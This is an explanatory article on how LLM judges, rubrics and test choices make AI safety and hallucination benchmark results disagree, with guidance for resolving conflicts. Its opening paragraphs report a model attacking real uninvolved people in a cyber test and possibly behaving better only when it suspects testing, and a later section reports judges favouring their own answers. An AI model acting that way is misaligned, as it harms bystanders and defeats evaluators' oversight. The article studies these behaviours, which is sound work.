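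It can be hard to tell a safer model from one that is better at recognizing tests. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the task. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If test awareness explains it, the newer models might not behave better in real use.

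When a model suspects a test, its bad behavior is easier to interpret than its good behavior. In replays of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found its justifications invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight because it may depend on the model's suspicion.

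## Who or what judges the answers

Two evaluators can get the same answers from the same models to the same prompts and still report very different safety scores, because they judge the answers differently. In most large tests, the judge is a language model. Its labels depend on which model the evaluator picks, how the evaluator words the judge's instructions, and how bad an answer has to be to count as unsafe.

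In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five tests of harmful requests into a set of prompts and a scorer. All five tests draw their categories from AI companies' usage policies. A scorer consists of a judge model, its instructions and rubric, a scale, and a cutoff for "unsafe". They gave all five prompt sets to 13 open models and ran every scorer on every answer. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any disagreement between scorers on a prompt set is about identical text.

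### One set of answers, five unsafe rates

The table shows the results for the prompts from one of the tests, ForbiddenQuestions, averaged over the 13 models.

| Scorer | Judge model | What counts against an answer | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Giving some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | Not refusing, and being specific and convincing | 45% |
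| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Raising an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking a policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Containing specific harmful details | 12% |

Three of the scorers use the same judge model, so the range from 29% to 45% comes from the instructions, scale and cutoff. All five rates could be right. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid a subject entirely may care about any answer, while someone worried about practical help for criminals should prefer a scorer that checks for specific details.

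Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared the effects of changing the scorer and changing the prompts. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points across scorers when the prompts were fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets when the scorer was fixed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. It does at least show that the scorer deserves as much scrutiny as the prompts, which usually get most of the attention.

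The scorers disagreed more often about HarmEval's prompts than about StrongREJECT's. HarmEval selected prompts with a program that detects toxic language, and the answers to them often fell into a gray area. StrongREJECT looked for requests with specific, checkable answers.

The rankings changed mainly in the middle. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of this comparison because it fails nearly everything and so can't separate models. Under all the remaining combinations of prompts and scorer, Gemma-2 was among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop them refusing were among the four least safe. But WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved nine places, and two other specialized models moved six. Any of these tests could therefore have warned a buyer off the modified models, but a choice between two models in the middle would have depended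 on the test used.

### Agreement about fraud and disagreement about privacy

An overall ranking can hide disagreements about particular harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell looked for these disagreements using a multitrait-multimethod comparison, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. Suppose a psychologist measures people's anxiety and anger using both a questionnaire and ratings from a friend. The questionnaire's anxiety scores should agree more with the friends' anxiety ratings than with the questionnaire's anger scores. If they don't, the scores may reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than how anxious they are.

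Here the harm categories take the place of anxiety and anger, and the safety tests take the place of the questionnaire and the friends. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated two average rank correlations between rankings of the 13 models:

| Harm category | Same harm, different tests | Different harms, same test |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
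| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud passes, because different tests' fraud rankings agree slightly more than one test's rankings on different harms do. Privacy fails badly, because one test's privacy ranking predicts the same test's fraud ranking much better than it predicts another test's privacy ranking.

The result for fraud is weaker than it looks. Fraud was one of only four categories out of ten that passed, and the other three passed by less than 0.01. Both of fraud's correlations are also high, which suggests that models that help with fraud tend to help with everything else too. A high fraud score may therefore indicate little about fraud in particular.

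Differences in scoring may explain the result for privacy. Some prompts ask how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. One scorer penalizes any substantial explanation, while another penalizes an answer only if it gives step-by-step instructions. Scorers also differ on refusals that go on to explain the subject. However, Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by their labels, so two tests' "privacy" prompts may ask about different things. They treat the whole analysis as exploratory. When two privacy rankings conflict, the first thing to check is what each test counts as a privacy harm.

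### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

A scorer involves several choices. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang changed only the wording of the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, using 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 shared the same definition of a harmful answer, which was one with specific, actionable information that would help someone do what the request describes.

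DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Very similar instructions could produce much of this difference. The rate was 20.3% when the instructions began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when they began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". GPT-4.1's rate varied by no more than 2.1 points.

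The ranking was much steadier than the rates. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings from two wordings was 0.89, which means that they put roughly 19 pairs of models in 20 in the same order. DeepSeek was always the least safe. Only two pairs changed places:

- **GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:** GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate under nine wordings, Sonnet had it under two, and they tied under one.
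- **Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:** Sonnet had the higher rate under 11 wordings, and Kimi had it under one, by 0.6 points.

GPT-4.1 also tied with Kimi under one wording and with MiniMax M2 under another. When Zhang redrew the requests at random, both pairs changed order between wordings in more than half of the draws, so a different set of 400 requests could easily have added them to the list. Sonnet also judged its own answers, which could bias its comparisons with GLM-5 and Kimi.

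Half of the wordings told the judge to check each claim in an answer separately, and half told it to judge the answer as a whole. The average harmful rate was 10.7% when the judge checked each claim and 13.6% when it judged whole answers. Judging whole answers raised Sonnet's rate from about 11% to 17% but lowered MiniMax's from 2.8% to 0.4%. Rewording the instructions without changing the approach moved a model's rate by as much as 10.8 points on average, so the phrasing mattered more than the choice between the two approaches.

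Most of the instability came from copyright requests. The harmful rate for requests to reproduce protected text varied by 39.6 points between wordings, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it accounts for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate changed. Copyright also differed from the other categories in the studies by Larsen and by Stewart and colleagues, which is another reason to report HarmBench scores without it.

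Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate. In another analysis with three judge models, the average correlation between rankings fell to 0.74. But the judges also used different wordings, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from changing the judge.

### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Some judges can also label an answer as ambiguous, usually for half a point. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) found that this label can decide the ranking when the models are small. Small models often give incoherent or off-topic replies, which are neither refusals nor useful to someone trying to cause harm.

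Suppose model C gives 30 safe answers, 60 ambiguous ones and 10 harmful ones, and model D gives 62, 8 and 30. Their safety scores out of 100 depend on how the evaluator treats the ambiguous answers:

| Ambiguous answers count as | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 60 | 66 |
| Safe | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful | 30 | 62 |
| Nothing (left out) | 75 | 67 |

Shaik and colleagues compared two judges on 16 small models' answers to HarmBench. GPT-4o labeled 55% of the answers ambiguous, and Llama 3.1 405B labeled 47%. A model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with Llama, depending on how the researchers scored the ambiguous answers. On a simpler test with short, obviously unsafe requests, GPT-4o labeled only 6% of the answers ambiguous, and the ranks varied by less than one place.

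The two judges gave opposite verdicts, one safe and the other harmful, in only 4% of cases. Yet Llama labeled 15.6% of the answers harmful and GPT-4o only 6.8%, mostly because Llama labeled many answers harmful that GPT-4o called ambiguous. Reporting only the average score hides this difference. Shaik and colleagues recommend publishing the share of ambiguous answers next to the score, which would also let readers try the other treatments.

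This problem matters a great deal to someone choosing a model small enough to run on a phone, but less in a comparison of leading chatbots, because larger models produce far fewer ambiguous answers.

### Judges of hallucination

Truthfulness tests have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares a 2024 version of HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, with FaithJudge, a newer method from the same company. FaithJudge uses a general language model to judge each summary. The model is first given other models' summaries of the same article, with hallucinations that people have marked and classified.

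They tested both methods on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten models' summaries of each. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones (87%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two figures, is 84%. Guessing would give 50%, and HHEM got 53% when it judged whole summaries. The comparison is unfair to HHEM because Bao and colleagues had built FaithBench from articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed.

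The difference also affected the ranking of the ten models. Ten models make 45 pairs. Compared with the ranking from human labels, FaithJudge reversed six pairs and Vectara's existing leaderboard reversed 16. Those figures correspond to Kendall correlations of

1 − 2 × 6/45 = 0.73

1 − 2 × 16/45 = 0.29

if there were no ties. So two methods from the same company, used for the same purpose, could give a buyer quite different rankings.

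FaithJudge was much less reliable on harmless additions, which the human labelers called "benign" hallucinations. For example, a summary might correctly name a vaccine's maker when the article doesn't. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84 benign cases. Even the ranking from human labels changed depending on whether Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable cases. The evaluator first has to decide whether a true but unsupported detail should count as an error, because a better detector can't settle that.

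FaithJudge also needs people to label several summaries of every article it uses. An evaluator who replaces the articles has to pay for new labels.

A more recent comparison shows how far current judges differ. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Five judges with the same instructions checked each model's answers to 200 scenarios for hallucinations.

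| Judge | Granite coach | Qwen coach | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 17.5 |

When the five judges scored identical answers, their flag rates ranged from 3.5% to 21.5% for the Granite coach and from 4.5% to 39% for the Qwen coach. All five ranked the Granite coach ahead, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap between the coaches was larger than its margin of error. Someone who used any of the other four judges would have had little reason to prefer either coach.

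The strictest judge may not be the most accurate. One of the two commercial judges raised hallucination flags that no other judge supported, and no dental expert has graded the answers. Still, the table shows why hallucination rates from different tests can't be compared. If one company tested the Qwen coach with the Granite judge and another tested the Granite coach with GPT-6.1 Sol, they would publish rates of 4.5% and 21.5%. The Qwen coach would look far better, even though every judge ranked it second.

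### Do judges favor their own family?

Companies often use their own models as judges, and these judges may unfairly favor answers from the same company's models. This favoritism is hard to measure because those answers may score higher simply because they're better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers can give a misleading measure of bias, because the answers differ in quality. In the study, judges from four families of older open models chose between pairs of answers. Qwen judges supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than they supported other families' answers, while Yi judges showed no preference for Yi's. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and judges from the other families also rated them that way. The researchers therefore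 kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's and Yi's answers each got 7.6 points more support from judges in their own family than from other judges. Across the four families, this own-family advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used a similar method on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer,

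self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. For example, if the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is 1.2 places. The models favored themselves with and without a rubric, and slightly less when told which model wrote each answer. In simulated conversations with patients, the average self-preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

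Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of their own family's answers much better than that of other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the measured favoritism by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the favoritism.

Other evaluators found little or no favoritism. DeShong and colleagues detected none among their five judges, though with only two small coaches they could have missed a modest effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports no strong tendency for judges to pass their own family's answers more often, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items exist in a catalog. Its error, measured against human labels, was almost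 the same for answers from its own developer's model as for the others.

The type of question may explain some of the difference. Checking whether an item is in a catalog leaves less room for taste than choosing the best of eight medical answers. But a definite question may not be enough to prevent favoritism. Ansari and colleagues cite research by Pombal and colleagues in which it persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria. If two models have similar scores and one comes from the judge's family, the safest check is to have a judge from a third company label the same answers.

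### How a judge's mistakes reverse a ranking

Favoritism is one case of a more general problem, which is that a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose a judge catches a share s of a model's harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of its harmless ones. Then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s and f are the same for both models, and s is larger than f, the model with the higher true rate also has the higher measured rate, apart from chance. A strict or sloppy judge will then change the scores and shrink the gap between the models without changing their order.

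Now suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both models, but wrongly flags 1% of model A's harmless answers and 8% of model B's. This could happen if B explains its refusals at length and the judge mistakes the explanations for help. The table shows what the judge would flag in every 100 answers.

| Per 100 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 10 | 6 |
| Harmful and flagged | 9.0 | 5.4 |
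| Harmless but flagged | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Total flagged | 9.9 | 12.9 |

Model B is safer, but the judge makes it look more dangerous. A larger test wouldn't fix this. With 10,000 answers from each model, the margins of error would be small, so the evaluator would be confident in the wrong ranking.

False flags matter so much here because harmful answers are rare. Of every 100 answers B gives, 94 are harmless, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. An evaluator who reports only that the judge "catches 90% of harms" leaves out the false-flag rate, which is more important.

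### Correcting the score with human labels

If people label some of the answers, the evaluator can estimate s and f and work backward. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form that suits harmful rates:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

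For the two models,

A: (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.10

B: (0.129 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.06

which recovers the true rates and the right order.

The correction works only if the evaluator estimates the errors separately for each model. Using one set of labeled answers to correct both models' rates halves the labeling work, but with an average f of 4.5%, the corrected rates would be 6.3% for A and 9.8% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 3.0 to 3.5 points.

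*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, so Fiedler could calculate that Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Method | Gemma's lead, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma's lead, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
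| Raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared correction made the error worse. The separate corrections were almost useless because their margins of error covered about 100 points or more. The correction formula divides by s − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Both judges marked Gemma's answers poorly, with a J of only 0.09 for one and 0.18 for the other, and dividing by such small numbers made the margins wide. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish J for each model and make weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

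One of these judges belongs to Gemma's own family and still underrated Gemma, so a judge's family does not reliably predict whether it will overrate or underrate a model.

A different correction did better. The evaluator has people label a random sample of each model's answers, then adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between their labels and the judge's. Suppose the judge flags 12.9% of all of model B's answers. In a random sample of 200, it flags 26 (13%) and people find 12 harmful (6%). The judge's rate is 7 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate is 12.9 − 7 = 5.9%. Fiedler tested a refined version that gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead with both judges but overstated the lead, at 13 to 15 points.

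Any correction adds its own uncertainty. If people check 200 harmless answers from each of models A and B, the uncertainty in f alone gives the corrected difference a margin of about ±4.5 points, which is larger than the true gap of 4. With 1,000 each, the margin falls to about ±2. With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of the judge's errors rested on three labeled items, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative.

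### Agreement can be misleading

Evaluators often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. That figure can be high for a judge that is useless. If 5 answers in 100 are harmful, a program that calls everything safe agrees with a perfect human labeler 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

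For the program, both kinds of agreement are 95%, so κ is 0. A perfect judge would get 1.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on general answer quality. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. A judge could also do well on one set of labels and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Evaluators should therefore check a judge on the kind of answers it will label.

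A judge can also give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time they repeated a comparison, yet both strongly favored answers in a particular position. The older judges that Awuni and colleagues tested changed their choice in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places. This position bias affects tests that ask a judge to pick the better of two answers. Evaluators can avoid it by having the judge label each answer separately, or reduce it by running each comparison in both orders.

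LLM safety judges disagree most on subjects that people also disagree about. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on answers from GPT-4o-mini. Their ratings were fairly close on requests involving violence and other obvious harms. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. Some judges' labels also changed when the researchers translated or paraphrased an answer.

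### Panels, fixed rubrics and people

A panel of judges can cancel out individual mistakes if the judges make different ones. If three judges each wrongly flag 8% of model B's harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags only 1.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still wrongly flags 8%. Language models with similar training data may well share mistakes, so a panel of three can correct far fewer of them than three independent judges would.

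Results from real panels are mixed. Tamber and colleagues combined three judge models in FaithJudge and got a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, better than any of the three alone. But another model, o3-mini, reached 84.0% by itself, and adding it to the panel lowered the panel's accuracy to 80.2%. In *CAREBench*, a weighted panel matched human labels better than one that gave its three judges equal votes. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on a panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a balanced panel. A panel also can't resolve a dispute over what the rubric means. If five judges outvote Claude Haiku on financial advice, the evaluator ends up with the majority's policy without having deliberately chosen it.

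A precise rubric helps with that. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, gave the most consistent rates across prompt sets. A consistent scorer can still be wrong, though, and a strict rubric will miss harms that don't come with details. Zhang's 12 wordings produced very different rates even though they shared one definition of harm. Evaluators who want comparable scores therefore need identically worded instructions, the same version of the judge model and the same cutoff.

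Human labels are the best check, but people also disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two language technology researchers chose the same label for only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers. Tamber and colleagues note that FaithBench's labelers often disagreed about benign and questionable hallucinations, and that some of the labels were wrong. The setup can also bias people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls people toward agreeing with it.

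A careful evaluator would have at least two people label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and would report how often they agreed. The answers should be a random sample from each model, because checking only those on which two judges disagree would never reveal a mistake that both judges made.

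## Deciding between results that conflict

Labeling answers by hand can settle a conflict between two tests, but it takes days. Many conflicts have a cause that someone can find in an hour, so it makes sense to start with the quick checks. The estimates in this table are rough and assume two models and two tests of about 1,000 items each.

| Step | Cost | Sign that it has found the cause | Usual mistake |
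|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim to be decided | Half an hour | One test contains nothing like the task in the claim | Asking only "which is safer?" |
| 2. Confirm the model version and settings | An hour or two, perhaps an email | Matching the versions or settings removes the conflict | Assuming that one name means one system |
| 3. Check chance | Minutes, with item-by-item results | At least one lead is smaller than its margin of error | Seeing a conflict because only one lead is significant |
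| 4. Compare what each test measures | An hour or two | The same answer can pass one rubric and fail the other | Going by the tests' titles |
| 5. Read the items on which the models differ | Half a day for 60 items | Many of the items share a feature that has nothing to do with the claim | Reading only the items that a favorite model failed |
| 6. Swap one component at a time | Nothing for a new scoring rule, days for new agent runs | The order of the models changes with a single swap | Changing several components at once |
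| 7. Have people label disputed answers | About 20 hours for 200 answers and two people | People side clearly with one judge | Asking people which answer they prefer |
| 8. Decide which result bears on the claim | An hour | The cause explains why one test fits the claim better | Averaging the two results |

A buyer can stop as soon as a step settles the claim, even if the two tests still disagree.

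### The claim, the versions and the margin

A usable claim includes the task, the users, the failure and the smallest difference that matters. "Model A is safer" includes none of these, so a better claim would be "When our lawyers summarize supplier contracts, A adds unsupported statements at least two points less often than B." People who write the claim down before looking at the scores will also find it harder to favor whichever test supports the model they already like.

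The claim in question may immediately rule out one of the tests. A model's average score on a set of prompts describes its performance in a particular use only if the prompts resemble a random sample from that use. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that they generally don't. If one of the two tests has no long documents, its ranking is weak evidence of how the models handle contracts, and the lawyers can ignore the conflict.

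The two evaluators may also have tested different systems. Yu and colleagues advise evaluators to record the exact service and date, a checksum of the model's weights, any quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), the sampling settings, the system message and the version of the judge. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka argue in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* that much of the variation in rankings comes from implementation choices that the reported scores don't show.

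The same test can rank models differently when different groups run it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared some of its rankings with those Stanford's HELM project published for the same tests. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten tests but only 0.25 on four others, which compared a freely written answer with a fixed label. HELM put worked examples in its prompts and Desai's team did not, which probably changed how the models formatted their answers. But only three models appeared in both sets of results, so both averages are very rough.

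People often mistakenly think two results conflict because only one is statistically significant. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on one test and by 2 on another, and each lead has a margin of error of 4 points. Only the 5-point lead is statistically significant, but the results are compatible because the leads differ by 3 points, and the margin of error on that difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A clear conflict requires leads in opposite directions, both larger than their margins of error.

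Those margins may be too narrow for agents. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated runs often vary more than the standard formula predicts, especially when models use tools. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judge models, the judges' kappa scores spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench, so a difference that would hardly matter on JudgeBench could move a judge several places on MT-Bench.

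### What the tests contain

Two safety tests with the same label may rank the same models very differently. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests and grouped the tests by the concept each was meant to measure. Within the groups for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative. Tests of abilities such as reasoning agreed much more consistently.

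A test's format, meaning how it collects and scores answers, can affect how it ranks models more than the concept it measures. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated that sharing a concept raised the correlation between two tests' rankings by 0.14, while sharing a format raised it by 0.28. When they divided formats only into tests judged by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer raised the correlation. So when two tests conflict, it's worth comparing their formats before looking for a deeper reason.

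A quick way to compare two rubrics is to try to write an answer that passes one and fails the other, such as a summary that correctly names a vaccine's maker when the source doesn't. If such answers are easy to write, both rankings may be right.

Reading a test's items can show what it measures when the rubric doesn't. On BBQ, a test of social bias, models' accuracy rankings were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

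DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, has a model predict whether a person of a given race, gender, age and education earns more than $50,000. A model scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more information about real inequality may therefore look more biased, which could explain why scores on this test tended to fall as scores on knowledge tests rose.

The most useful items to read are those that only one of the two models passed. A reviewer can read 15 that only A passed and 15 that only B passed from each of the two tests, or 60 in all. If one in ten of a test's disagreements comes from a faulty item, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of these. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for the reviewer to excuse a favorite's mistakes.

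### Swapping components and labeling answers

Reading about two tests may suggest why their results conflict, and an experiment can confirm the cause. For the experiment, an evaluator can replace one test's items, settings, judge or scoring rule with the other test's.

Two versions of four components make 16 combinations, but these require only four sets of answers per model, because a model's answers depend only on the items and the settings. Two of those sets already exist. The other combinations need only new labels or new arithmetic. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 53 models and 56 tests with at most 1,000 items each, or roughly 20 minutes per model and test. Some of the models were commercial and ran on their developers' computers, so the average for the rest was higher.

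It helps to make each swap in both directions. Suppose model A leads by 6 points on test X and model B leads by 4 on test Y. Scoring X with Y's judge cuts A's lead to 1 point, but scoring Y with X's judge only cuts B's lead to 3. The judge makes a big difference on X but not on Y, so it can't be the whole cause of the disagreement. Some swaps are impossible. For example, a judge that compares answers with a supplied document can't score a quiz that has no documents.

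If the judge seems to be the cause, human labelers can focus on the answers that the two judges labeled differently. For example, if each model gave 1,000 answers and the judges disagreed on 80 of A's and 30 of B's, the labelers would have 110 answers to read instead of 2,000. They should still see a random sample of the other answers.

To support a claim that one model is safer or more accurate, labelers have to judge safety or accuracy, not just which answer they prefer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked medical models by which of two answers clinicians preferred, then ranked them again with the clinicians' ratings of harmlessness and accuracy overriding those preferences. Several cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. The clinicians didn't all test the same models on the same cases, so part of the change may reflect harder cases. Giving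 both models identical items would avoid this problem.

The last step may show that only one test bears on the claim, that both do, or that neither does. If both do, they usually cover different parts of the claim, and the buyer has to weigh them. It is fine to conclude that neither does. If neither test resembles the company's own work, a small test built from the company's prompts will be more useful than further work on the conflict.

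### Agreement with other tests

A result can seem more trustworthy when it agrees with most other tests. *Benchmark^2* (2026) scores this agreement as the average Kendall correlation between a test's ranking of models and the rankings from other tests in the same domain. It calls an average above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) argue against using a fixed cut-off to decide whether two benchmarks agree, because the result depends heavily on which models are compared. The correlation between Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. Agreement was lower among models of similar quality, and the tests almost never agreed on the top three.

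Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing at least ten randomly chosen models, using a combined ranking from several tests as the reference, and judging a test's agreement with that reference against what is typical for other tests. Together these changes cut the standard deviation of the agreement score from 0.31 to 0.10. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for small groups of models that rank close together, which is closer to what most buyers need.

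A stable agreement score can still mislead. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) warns that two measures of persuasion may agree only because both track general capability.

The choice of tests can also give a low agreement score to the only test that measures something different. If four refusal tests correlate at 0.7 with one another and at −0.5 with a single over-refusal test, the over-refusal test has an average agreement of −0.5, while each refusal test has 0.4. Dropping the over-refusal test would raise the others to 0.7, but the remaining tests would not measure needless refusals.

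### Tuning the models alike before testing

Models may also rank differently because their developers prepared them for different tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating. A developer can include examples of a common type of task in the training data without including any test questions, but the model still has an advantage over one that has rarely seen the task.

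Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same practice. Before each of 24 tests, they trained 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on that test's practice questions. The average Kendall correlation between tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two tests agreed on which model was better for about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics tests, without using training data.

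This is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes many conflicts between ability tests. Whether the new ranking is the right one depends on the claim being made. A company that plans to train a model further on its own data should compare how well the models do after training, while one that will use the model as it comes needs the original scores. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is still useful for that second purpose.

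None of the 24 tests measured safety. Using the method on a safety test could erase the difference a buyer wants to know about, because practice on harmful requests would teach both models to refuse them.

### Choosing between models A and B

Suppose the checks are finished and the conflict remains because the tests measure different things. Two invented models have these failure rates:

| Failure | Model A | Model B |
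|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an unsupported statement | 4% | 10% |
| Questions answered wrongly from memory | 30% | 8% |
| Harmful requests that the model helps with | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | 12% | 3% |

The best choice depends on the product:

| Product | Choice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Document summarizer | A | A tenth of the documents look harmful, and a refusal costs over 6.7 times as much as an unsupported summary |
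| Question answering from memory | B | A gets 70% right, B gets 50%, and a wrong answer costs less than 0.91 of what a right one earns |
| Question answering, partly from documents | B | More than 79% of questions come with a document |
| Public chatbot | B | One harmful answer is more than 4,490 times as bad as a needless refusal |

For the summarizer, A produces 6 fewer bad summaries per 100 documents. Its weakness is that it may refuse harmless documents that look dangerous, such as police reports. Let s be the share of documents that look harmful, and let r be the cost of a refusal as a multiple of the cost of an unsupported summary. If the over-refusal rates carry over to documents, A is better as long as

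6 > 9 × s × r

With s = 0.1, r would have to exceed 6.7. That seems unlikely, because a user notices a refusal immediately but may never notice an unsupported sentence. If every document looked harmful, as might happen with some police files, the choice would change once r exceeded 0.67.

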